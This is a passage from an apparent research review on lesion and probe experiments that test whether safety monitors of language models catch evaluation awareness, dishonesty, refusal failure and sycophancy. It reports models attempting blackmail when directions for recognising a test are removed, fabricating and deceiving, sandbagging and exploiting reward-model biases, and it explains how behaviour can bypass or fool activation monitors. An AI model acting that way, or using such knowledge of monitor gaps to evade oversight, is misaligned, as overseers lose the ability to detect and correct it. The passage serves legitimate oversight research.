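| Patient | Task A | Task B | Difference | Conventional criteria | With Crawford and Garthwaite's requirement |
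|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 | Dissociation | No dissociation |
| 2 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −2.1 | Dissociation | Dissociation |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 | No dissociation | No dissociation |

Patient 1's scores on the two tasks merely fall on either side of the cutoff. Patient 3's scores differ greatly, but neither shows an impairment. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a dissociation logically requires only a difference between tasks, and by that definition patient 3 has one too. Dropping the other requirements also makes real dissociations easier to detect.

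For a model, random lesions can replace healthy people as the control group. The researcher calculates the difference in performance between the tasks after each random lesion, then checks whether the difference after the lesion of M is unusual. A bypass claim also requires the equivalence test to show that falsification hardly changed. If removing M lowered two-hop accuracy by 90 points and falsification by 30, the tasks would clearly differ, but half of the falsification would have depended on M.

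### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose a lesion changes the behaviour in none of n independent cases. If the true rate of change is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, none of which changed | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% |

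For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation. The first two rows match the numbers of passages in the language and line-width experiments on Claude. Even if no continuation had changed in either experiment, the swap could still affect a quarter of similar passages. Experiments of that size can show that a task usually survives an intervention, but they cannot rule out exceptions that an overseer would care about.

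The formula requires independent cases, and repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and found no blackmail in 180 runs without intervention, 30 on each of six prompts. If some feature of those six prompts discourages blackmail, it affects all 180 runs. The bound of 1.7 percent therefore applies to the average rate on these six prompts, not to similar prompts. With six independent prompts, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 39 percent of such prompts would produce any blackmail in 30 runs.

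Statisticians often express the cost of repetition as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If ρ were 0.2, the 180 runs would give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 11 percent. When every run has the same result, the researcher cannot estimate ρ from those runs and has to use other experiments.

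Nadaf treats the prompt rather than the individual answer as the unit of analysis. Across 2,100 answers, the misalignment rate was 27.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 21.3 to 34.6 percent. If the answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8 to 29.6 percent. Roughly 170 independent answers would give an interval as wide as the one reported. Testing whether the result generalises requires new prompts, because extra runs only make the estimate for each existing prompt more precise.

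Using the same prompts with and without the lesion makes the estimate of its effect more precise, because differences between prompts cancel out. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing the random direction changed the classification of only four of the 50 responses, three one way and one the other. The approximate 90 percent interval for the change is −10 to 2 percentage points. It would have been −20 to 12 if the two sets of responses had come from unrelated prompts.

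### How the scale can create a dissociation

Suppose a lesion reduces the log-odds of success by 1 on each of two tasks. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) If the model normally succeeds 50 percent of the time on the first task, its success rate falls to 27 percent. If it normally succeeds 98 percent of the time on the second, the rate falls to 95 percent. The same change in log-odds therefore produces losses of 23 and 3 percentage points, which makes the lesion seem to impair the first task and spare the second.

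Falls in success rate from 50 to 40 percent and from 98 to 88 percent are equal in percentage points, but the second is almost five times as large in log-odds. Neither scale is always correct, since the log-odds may be closer to what the model computes while the percentage is closer to what an overseer cares about. A dissociation is more convincing if it appears on both scales, or if the tasks had similar success rates before the lesion.

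Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes this point more generally. If we don't know how a measurement relates to the underlying process, a single process can produce an interaction, in which one factor has a larger effect under some conditions than others. Henson therefore recommends comparing how two measures change across conditions, as in a reversed association. Researchers can also show that one factor affects only the first measure and another affects only the second. This requires accepting two null results, so Henson suggests estimating the probability that each effect lies within a certain range around zero.

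Although a true effect of zero is zero on every scale, the size of an equivalence margin depends on the scale. A margin of 5 percentage points allows a success rate to fall from 60 to 55 percent, a change of 0.2 in log-odds, or from 98 to 93 percent, a change of 1.3. A margin that is strict for one task can therefore hide a substantial effect on another.

### Searching for a lesion that spares the behaviour

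A researcher who tries lesions at many layers and directions will probably find one that appears to leave the behaviour intact. Suppose a lesion at any of 40 layers would reduce falsification from 60 to 45 percent, and the researcher does 20 runs for each layer. At any one layer, there is a 13 percent chance that the model still falsifies results in at least 12 of the 20 runs, which would look like no effect. If the layers' results are independent, we would expect this at about five layers, and the chance of it happening at one or more is over 99 percent. Reporting only the layer with the smallest apparent effect would make the behaviour seem to bypass M when it actually depends on M.

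The remedy is to choose the layer, direction and strength on one set of prompts, then test that choice once on prompts not used in the search. In this example, the rate at the chosen layer would probably return to about 45 percent. *From Behavior to Mechanism* went further by splitting its items in half, fitting a direction on each half and testing it on the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical, so the result did not depend on one lucky choice. Removing the directions reduced the unwanted responses from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other.

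Held-out prompts stop being an independent check if the researcher reuses them after each failed attempt, because they then become part of the search. The researcher should therefore report every attempt, including those in which the behaviour depended on M.

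## Results on evaluation awareness, honesty, refusal and sycophancy

Researchers have lesioned representations linked to several behaviours that matter for safety, including recognising a test, being honest, refusing harmful requests and giving in when a user objects. Most lesions changed the behaviour, but much of it usually remained, and few studies included the controls needed to explain why.

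### Evaluation awareness

If a model recognises a safety test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a lesion experiment on this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

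Gurnee and colleagues tested whether recognising the scenario as fake helped stop the model from blackmailing. They listed 28 words and word fragments that suggest a scenario is fake, such as "simulation" and "mock". Each had ranked in the J-lens's top 20 somewhere in the six versions of the prompt. They then removed the corresponding directions at every token, in all of the J-space's working layers.

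| | No lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Without the lesion, the model typically began its reasoning by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". With the lesion, the model treated the shutdown as real, and in a few runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most lesioned runs it still declined, because it considered blackmail wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one.

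Nanda objects that the lesion may only stop the model from saying certain words. A J-lens vector makes the model more likely to say the corresponding word, so removing the vector for "fictional" should make the model write "fictional" less often, even if it still represents the scenario as fictional in some other way. The fall from 71 to 3 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model stopped recognising the test.

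Word suppression might also explain the rise in blackmail, though less easily. The model reasons in writing before it acts. If it can't write that the scenario is a test, its later reasoning can't build on that premise, so it may act as if the threat were real. Its restraint would then have come from the written words and not from silent recognition. In the lesion on fourteen tasks, the researchers exempted likely next words to limit this kind of problem, but they mention no exemption here. The list includes "testing" but not "test", the word the model used in the example above, which counts against simple word suppression. However, the vectors for the two words probably overlap, so the lesion may have suppressed both.

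Gurnee and colleagues describe same-size controls for their work on Claude's descriptions of experience, but none for the blackmail scenario, even in the paper's appendices. We therefore don't know whether removing 28 unrelated directions would also have led to some blackmail.

In the appendix on evaluation awareness, the researchers test the J-lens only as a way to read that awareness. They scored each position by how much more strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" than 100 unrelated words. This score distinguished positions that another interpretability method had flagged as test-aware from the rest with an AUC of 0.853. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the score fell on all eleven, but the drop was statistically significant on only eight. "Fictional" and "simulation" are therefore a reasonable indicator of evaluation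 awareness, but these results do not show what the lesion removed.

A researcher could test Nanda's objection by blocking the same words at the output and leaving the activations alone. If blackmail rose as much as it did under the lesion, the effect would depend on the written reasoning. A researcher could also lesion only the prompt's tokens. The model could still write that the scenario is a test, so if it rarely did, the lesion must have affected more than its choice of words. The rewritten prompts could provide a third test, in which the directions are clamped to their values in the realistic version instead of set to zero.

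The runs also come from only six prompts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the 13 attempts were spread across them. A sign test by prompt would give p = 0.03 if all six prompts produced at least one attempt, and p = 0.25 if only three did.

The experiment shows at most that removing these directions makes Sonnet 4.5 more likely to attempt blackmail in this scenario. It does not test whether blackmail bypasses the J-space. Testing that would require lesioning words such as "leverage" and "threat" in the condition where the model sometimes attempts blackmail, and seeing whether the attempts stop.

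### Reflection training and honesty

Gurnee and colleagues also tried adding representations. They argue that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If so, training a model to give a principled answer when someone asks it to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random point in each.
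2. They added a question asking the model to reflect, for example on which principles it should be considering.
3. They showed the model 20 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and had it write a reflection that applied them to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any other part of the transcript.

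They then measured honesty on two benchmarks, without asking for a reflection. The fabrication benchmark has 27 long transcripts in which an agent fails to find a software bug and plants a fake one. The model has to summarise the agent's progress, and it scores from 0 if it admits the fabrication to 1 if it presents the bug as real. The deception benchmark has 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contain a hidden aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. The model scores 0 for refusing and disclosing the aim, 1 for promoting it, and 0.5 for doing neither. A language model graded five responses to each item.

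After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readouts before the model began its answer. The researchers removed the directions for 176 such words on the fabrication benchmark and 63 on the deception benchmark, in both the original and the trained model, to test whether these directions affected the model's behaviour.

| | Original model | Trained model | Gap |
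|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, no lesion | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Fabrication, lesion | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Deception, no lesion | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Deception, lesion | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Looking only at the trained model, we might think the lesion undid more than half of the improvement on deception, since the score rose by 0.18 and training had lowered it by 0.33. But the lesion also raised the original model's score by 0.10, which cannot be a reversal of training. The better measure is how much the gap between the two models shrank:

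share of the training effect removed = 1 − (gap with lesion / gap without lesion)

The gap shrinks by about a quarter for deception (1 − 0.25/0.33) and by five sixths for fabrication (1 − 0.03/0.18). The deception figure depends on the scale. If we treat the scores as proportions and convert them to log-odds, the deception gap shrinks by about half, from 2.45 to 1.13. The fabrication figure changes less, rising to 89 percent.

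The lesion did not change the original model's fabrication score, so it probably doesn't make models dishonest in general. This is only a partial control, though, because training had strengthened these directions and the lesion presumably removed less from the original model than from the trained one. Nanda's objection to the blackmail lesion could also apply here, because a model has to put an admission into words. Lesioning unrelated directions and blocking the words at the output would be useful controls here as well.

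There is good evidence that most of the training's effect on fabrication depended on these directions. With only 27 transcripts, the remaining gap of 0.03 could be noise. Much of the effect on deception survived the lesion, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it runs through words missing from their list or changes the lens does not capture. Even after the lesion, the trained model deceived less than the original, unlesioned model, so an overseer shouldn't treat the absence of these words as a sign of deception.

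### What a truth probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues studied honesty by starting with a monitor, a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the probe's whole direction at one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct changed 18.1 percent of the model's answers. The direction therefore affects some answers, but most stayed the same without it.

They then removed different sets of 16 features, to see whether the features that move the probe's reading are the ones that change the answers:

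| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's score, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Those that rank high both for alignment with the probe and for effect on the answer | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Those most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Those to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
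| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Again, removing the features most aligned with the probe moved its reading more, but changed fewer answers, than removing those that ranked high on both measures. The size of the lesion can't explain why fewer answers changed, because removing the aligned features took away 13.9 percent of the activation's length, against 5.7 percent for the others.

The features in the first row, however, had the largest effect on both the answers and the probe, so what a probe reads and what drives behaviour can overlap considerably. A researcher who wants to know what a deployed probe responds to should consider how active a feature is as well as how closely it aligns with the probe.

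Removing more features did not always change more answers. As the team removed, one by one, the features that ranked high on both measures, the share of changed answers rose to 31 percent at 96 features, then fell to 10 percent once all 126 were gone. The last features pushed the answers in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the effect of the others. A researcher who tested only the removal of all 126 would have missed about two thirds of the maximum effect.

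Tiwari and colleagues also found that similarly accurate probes can read different features. They trained logistic-regression probes with different levels of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. All were between 98 and 100 percent accurate on their training data, but the most regularised probe and the unregularised one shared only about four of their 30 most heavily weighted features. A lesion result for one probe may therefore not apply to another, even if the two give almost the same readings on their training data.

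This experiment covers true-or-false answers from one model instructed to lie. It does not show that the same features drive deception when a model has not been told to lie.

### Signals that the model does not act on

A monitored signal can occur without the behaviour it seems to predict. Gurnee and colleagues found an example by asking Sonnet 4.5 to make choices with no generally accepted right answer, such as between improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. When the model clearly preferred one option, they started its answer for it with the other.

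Just after that choice, the word "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the J-space. It was much weaker when the answer began with the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that made no sense for a third person, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing more expensive food. Despite the strong "BUT" signal after the disliked option, the model argued for that option in 88 percent of cases and ended its turn in 11 percent. In the one remaining case it retracted the choice, but only to say that it had no preferences. After factual errors and nonsensical third-person choices, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and argued for the given answer in only 3 percent of cases.

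The researchers describe the signal as an objection that the model does not voice. Dehaene and colleagues see other unspoken content in the J-space, such as signs of deceptive intent, as evidence of covert deliberation. But deliberation should be able to affect what the model does, and nobody has tested whether "BUT" has any effect. A test could remove its direction, which might make the model end its turn less often, or strengthen it, which might make the model disagree openly. Without such a test, we know only that the signal is readable and that the model's writing usually doesn't reflect it.

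In the blackmail scenario, the signal also appeared without the behaviour. The J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and part of the word "blackmail" in one example of the scenario, but the unlesioned model never attempted blackmail. A monitor that flagged those words could therefore have raised a false alarm.

Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose. If an overseer wants to stop harmful acts, an alarm when no such act occurs wastes a reviewer's time. But "BUT" could be useful to an overseer who wants to know when a model is arguing against its own preference, because a reader couldn't tell this from the text.

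### Refusal

Refusal shows how much a result can depend on how the behaviour is defined. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) identified 50 neurons, out of about 350,000 in the open model Qwen3-4B, that affect whether the model begins its response to a harmful request with refusal words. On 200 new prompts, removing these neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words over words of agreement by 57 percent, while removing 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2 percent.

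By that measure, more than half of refusal depends on the 50 neurons. But when the team read the model's responses to 520 harmful prompts, they found the lesion had mostly changed how the model refused. The type of response changed in 80 percent of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses gave harmful help, all with disclaimers. The model still gave warnings even when the team removed 500 neurons.

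The same paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as switching to compliance on the small set of prompts used to find the neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the result above. This test used much shorter responses and may have counted a warning as compliance, or the lesion may have worked better on the prompts used to design it. The larger test better measures how often the model gave harmful help, because it scored warnings separately.

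The effect also varied between models and topics. A similar lesion reduced the preference for refusal words by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen3-4B, the lesion changed 7 of 17 responses to prompts about suicide from unclear answers to refusals, so the same neurons can make some refusals more likely and others less likely.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) report a larger effect in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They identified a set of features, less than 2 percent of the total, that contribute to refusal in several small models. When they suppressed these features in a Llama 3.2 model, the refusal rate on 520 new prompts fell from 96.2 to 48.7 percent. Suppressing or amplifying an equal number of random features moved the rate by no more than about 8 points from its average. This control is useful, but the random features may be less active than the refusal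 features, so suppressing them may change the model's activations less.

About half of the refusals in that model therefore depended on the identified features. The other half may still have depended on the same information, because the lesion could have missed some of it. The features come from a decomposition of the MLP layers that leaves some error and does not cover the attention layers. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many of the other responses were harmful. In the Qwen experiment, most of the responses that no longer contained the stock refusal still gave no harmful help.

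The same team tested whether keeping the features stable would preserve refusal. Training Qwen3-4B further on reasoning tasks lowered its refusal rate from 99 to 70 percent, but the rate stayed above 95 percent when they added a penalty for changing the identified features. This supports the view that the features matter. Applying the same penalty to random features would show whether these particular ones are needed.

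### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Aamir and Bin Adil (*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, 2026) studied one form of it, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They tested eight open models, five Qwen2.5 and three Llama, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, and the user then pushed back by expressing doubt, citing an authority, showing distress or appealing to what other people thought.

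To find a candidate "capitulation" direction, the researchers used questions on which a model switched to a wrong answer after one kind of pushback but kept its answer after another, and averaged the difference between the two sets of activations. They decided in advance that the direction had to separate the two outcomes on held-out questions with an AUC of at least 0.70 and do better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. The direction met this standard in all three larger models but in none of the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. As a positive control, the researchers used the same method to look for a direction that distinguished prompts with pushback from prompts without it, and found one that did so perfectly in every model.

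They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and measured how often each gave up a correct answer:

| Model | AUC of the direction | Change in rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passes) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (barely passes) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fails) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent, a 27 percent relative reduction. The share of cases in which the model withdrew its answer without giving another barely changed, so the model did not simply become more evasive.

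Aamir and Bin Adil use Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control and say that removing its direction had no effect, but the interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, the full effect seen in the 7B model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so there is little evidence that the removal had a larger effect in the 7B model. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a 4.8-point reduction. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself, with changes of the same size, would be a better negative control.

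The paper also suggests that removing a direction affects behaviour only if the direction passes the paper's standard by a comfortable margin. Three models are too few to establish this, especially since one of the two null results is inconclusive.

The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the prompts. Each question appeared once with each kind of pushback, so whenever a model gave in on a question in one case and held firm in another, the kind of pushback differed too. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 percent of the attention heads in the first layer seemed to predict whether the model would give in, although that layer is too early to represent such a decision. In a later check, separate directions fitted for each kind of pushback all pointed at least partly the same way, which makes it less likely that the original direction represents only wording.

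The evidence supports only the conclusion that one direction contributes to capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly three quarters of the capitulation remained after the lesion, but this remainder may have depended on the same information in other directions. The team did not fit a new probe after the lesion to check.

*Perturbation Probing* reports a stronger effect in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B. Removing 20 neurons reduced capitulation over several turns from 36.7 percent to zero on 30 questions. If the questions are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. The lesion also made the model less likely to correct false claims. This side effect matters because pushback is sometimes right. In the study by Aamir and Bin Adil, the smallest model lost correct answers at five times the rate it fixed wrong ones, while the ratio for the largest model was 0.7. They tested their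 lesion only on initially correct answers, so we don't know whether it also made Qwen2.5-7B worse at accepting valid corrections.

### Measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil also describe five choices that could change the conclusions of a study like theirs:

| Choice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Running the model at lower numerical precision | About one outcome in ten changed |
| Counting a withdrawn answer as a wrong one | In Qwen2.5-1.5B, distress went from seeming less disruptive than simple doubt to seeming more disruptive |
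| Rewording the pushback without asking the model to reconsider | Models often objected to the pushback itself, for example by saying that they had no friends, and this accounted for 50 to 99 percent of apparent withdrawals |
| Using software that allows interventions | Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13 percent of cases, against less than 1 percent in the standard software |
| Applying a threshold designed for about 30 layers to hundreds of attention heads | The test rejected a head with an AUC of 0.840, although the threshold that corrected for the number of heads was 0.821 |

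Grading is a further source of error. A language model judged every response, and its verdicts matched one author's on 81 percent of a sample of 200. That sample came only from two of the smaller models, so the judge's accuracy on the larger models' responses is unknown.

The change of software can affect any lesion experiment, because the researcher needs access to the activations and may have to leave the system that normally runs the model. The repetitive loops were equally common with and without the lesion, so they did not bias the comparison in Llama. But they mean the researchers lesioned a model that already behaved differently from the one in their main behavioural tests. Before relying on a lesion result, an overseer should check that the unlesioned model behaves the same way in both systems.

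## From a tested route to a claim about monitoring coverage

A lesion or swap shows the route by which a model produced a behaviour in one set of runs. Coverage is the share of the relevant behaviour that a monitor would catch in use. To estimate coverage, an overseer also needs to know how often the model takes each route in use, and how often the monitor raises an alarm when the model takes that route.

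Suppose a researcher has shown that when a model falsifies results on 400 test prompts, it does so entirely through the monitored representation, M. The monitor could still miss half of these cases if its probe reads M poorly or its alarm threshold is too high. Users may also give the model tasks unlike the test prompts, and on those tasks it might falsify results by another route.

### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

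In this table, R is the proposed alternative route, as in the two-lesion design described earlier.

| Evidence from the tests | Strongest sentence it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable only: a probe predicts falsification from M, with no intervention | "On prompts like these, the monitor's score tends to be higher when the model falsifies results." | Whether falsification uses M at all |
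| Lesion effect: removing M reduces falsification more than random changes of the same size do | "On these prompts, some falsification depends on what the lesion removed." | Whether M carries the proposed concept, and what drives the remaining falsification |
| Specific swap effect: a new value in M changes the behaviour in the predicted way | "On these prompts, the value in M can determine what the model does." | Whether other routes can do the same |
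| Validated null: falsification survives a complete lesion of M that abolishes a control task, and any change is smaller than the chosen margin | "On these prompts, the model can falsify results at almost its usual rate without M." | Whether falsification uses M when M is intact |
| Double dissociation: removing R stops falsification but spares a task that needs M, and removing M does the reverse | "On these prompts, falsification needs R, and any need for M is smaller than the chosen margin." | How often the model falsifies results this way in use, and whether a monitor could read R |

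These claims apply only to the tested prompts and model version, and none of them gives a detection rate. Better evidence about the route can also count against the monitor. The double dissociation would mean that the model can falsify without using the representation the monitor reads. A monitor supported only by a correlation, on the other hand, might catch nearly every case.

### Detection and causation can come apart

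A monitor can detect a behaviour without reading its cause if it reads something that usually accompanies the behaviour. For many probes, this may be the wording of the text.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which earlier sections call AUC. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen example of the behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

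The study tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as those in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the bias probes scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and the sandbagging probes scored 0.51, compared with 0.89.

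A score of 0.51 is close to guessing. The probes had worked mainly when the behaviour was visible in the text, where a cheaper text monitor might have caught it too. A different probe might have found a readable representation that silent sandbagging passes through, so the result does not show that it bypasses all of them.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious intent. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. The probes then did much worse than guessing, ranking harmless prompts above malicious ones in more than nine out of ten pairs, so the remaining evidence was misleading them.

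A correlate can also become part of the probe's direction. The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* computed a refusal direction in Gemma 2 by subtracting the average activation of one class of prompts from that of the other. Removing this direction should have reduced refusals, but it raised them by 3 percentage points. When the direction was recalculated with a correction for variation within each class, removing it lowered refusals by 17 points.

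The post suggests that the first direction mostly encoded something else that differed between the classes, such as formality or sentence length. Suppose the causal concept lies along (1, 0), the irrelevant difference lies along (0, 1), and the class averages differ by (1, 5). A probe along (1, 5) separates the classes well, mainly by using the irrelevant difference. But removing that direction takes away only 4 percent of the causal component:

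(1, 0) − (1/26)(1, 5) = (0.96, −0.19)

This would explain why a monitor can detect refusal even though the direction it reads hardly affects refusal. The evidence is limited because the post covers two behaviours in four model families, and its author notes that later layers may have restored what the lesion removed. The post also reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every probe, but its table lists 0.49 for one probe on a Mistral model.

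The opposite failure occurs when a behaviour runs through M but the monitor reads M badly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A linear monitor could therefore miss information that the model stores and uses. If all falsification ran through M but the monitor raised an alarm in only 40 percent of cases, coverage would be 40 percent, even if the lesion and swap results were convincing.

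### Practised behaviour may leave the J-space

The route may also change. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a heavily reinforced behaviour could become automatic and stop using the J-space. In *No Space Like J-Space*, the blogger thezvi compares this to human skills, which take conscious attention at first and gradually become automatic.

The argument is plausible, but no experiment has yet observed a behaviour stop depending on the J-space. It also rests partly on the language and line-wrapping results, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Even if those results hold, they show only that some tasks do not need the J-space in a finished model, not that those tasks once needed it and stopped needing it with practice.

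Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context calls for. If so, inventing logs to fit an unfamiliar experiment should be harder to automate than making a simple edit to a score file. The researchers do not know how general this rule is.

The researchers therefore do not call J-space monitoring sufficient, writing that they "do not feel comfortable making the stronger claim". Besides automatic behaviour, they note that the J-lens is restricted to single tokens, so it could miss a plan whose central idea has no single-token name. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a readout containing "user", "deceive" and "model" would not show who is deceiving whom. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts or tell whether these contain noise or real content.

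Gurnee and colleagues still consider the J-lens a useful addition to other auditing methods. Nanda takes a similar view and expects it to miss some of what matters. Training a model against a monitor could make these gaps worse, because it may reward the model for behaving badly in ways the monitor cannot detect.

### Two test models whose training left traces

There is also evidence that harmful tendencies can remain readable after training. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

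The first model's developers trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat often on coding tasks and began to misbehave in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the J-lens's top ten at the start of the response.

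| Checkpoint | Deception-related words at the start of the response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | Essentially none |
| After the synthetic documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | Stronger |
| After safety training | Weaker, but still present |

One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers. It gave the model no test to cheat on, but "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" still dominated the readout in all three misaligned versions. The signal was clearest when the researchers made the response begin with "I". The signal was absent from every checkpoint on prompts unrelated to coding.

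The second model had learned that the systems scoring its answers had biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and that it should exploit them without telling the user. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts on all three kinds of prompt the researchers tried, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the readouts of a comparison model without this training. Neither word appeared in the misaligned model's readouts from the logit lens, the older method.

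These results count against the idea that trained-in misalignment is generally invisible to the J-lens. In the coding model, the signal grew while the model practised cheating, whereas it would eventually fade if the cheating became automatic. But the signal was already substantial before that practice began, so part of it may reflect the subject of the documents. Nanda raises a similar concern, that training a test model on a narrow subject can make it think about that subject all the time.

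In the terms of the table above, the traces are readable only, because the researchers did not remove them to see whether the misbehaviour stopped. They also measured the traces on ordinary prompts, so the results suggest that the J-lens could help identify a suspicious model, but don't show how many individual acts of cheating it would catch.

### A test across training checkpoints

To test for automatisation, a researcher could reward a behaviour throughout training and repeat the clamp test at several checkpoints. In the invented data below, the model at every checkpoint falsifies results in 10 percent of runs without the trigger.

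| Checkpoint | Falsifies results, with trigger | Same, with M clamped | Share of the trigger's effect that bypasses M | Falsifying runs that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 14% | 20% | 90% |
| Middle | 60% | 35% | 50% | 88% |
| Late | 80% | 73% | 90% | 35% |

At the middle checkpoint, half of the trigger's effect already bypasses M, but the alarm rate has barely changed because M remains active as a by-product. An overseer who tracked only the alarm rate would notice the bypass much later than one who also repeated the clamp test. thezvi expects monitors to detect traces of such a transition before it is complete, and this design would show whether they do.

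The researcher should recompute the J-lens or refit the probe at every checkpoint. If the new version restores the alarm rate, the signal has moved and the overseer needs an updated monitor. If the behaviour also survives a clamp on the newly fitted directions, the model has a route around them. Two-hop questions would show at each checkpoint whether the clamp still disrupts a behaviour that needs the J-space.

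Another copy of the model should receive the same amount of training on harmless tasks, to show which changes result from further training in general. Rewarding two similar harmful behaviours in the same model, one far more often than the other, would also help. If automatisation occurs, the more practised behaviour will depend less on the J-space.

### From one case to a general rule

Even a flawless result from one model may not hold in others. Goldberg (1995) made this criticism of neuropsychology in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, because the field often drew conclusions about all human minds from a few striking patients. A single dissociation proves that a pattern can exist, which matters if people believed it was impossible, but it does not show that the pattern is universal or even common.

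General brain damage can look selective when the person's abilities were uneven to begin with. Goldberg compared such damage to a flood that covers the valleys and leaves the peaks dry, and used his own vocabulary as an example. He grew up speaking Russian and moved to the United States as a young adult. When he was tired, he lost English words for household objects but kept abstract ones, while in Russian he tended to lose scientific terms and keep everyday words. If he had a stroke, a neuropsychologist might mistake these differences for evidence about how all brains organise language.

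One well-tested bypass is enough to refute the claim that a behaviour always runs through M, but even a well-tested case in which it does run through M cannot establish that claim, because the model might use another route on the next task.

The main J-space experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and results can differ even among these models. One lesion made descriptions of experience more detached in Sonnet and both Opus models, but Haiku became incoherent before its descriptions changed in any other way. The researchers do not know how the J-space varies with model size, and the replication on Qwen succeeded only in part. An overseer of a newer Claude model, or of any other company's model, should therefore treat these results as hypotheses to test.

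Goldberg also cited evidence that the brain areas a person uses for a task depend on their experience with it. Further training could similarly change which representations a model uses for a task. According to the forum post on safety probes, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

### What updates do to a fixed monitor

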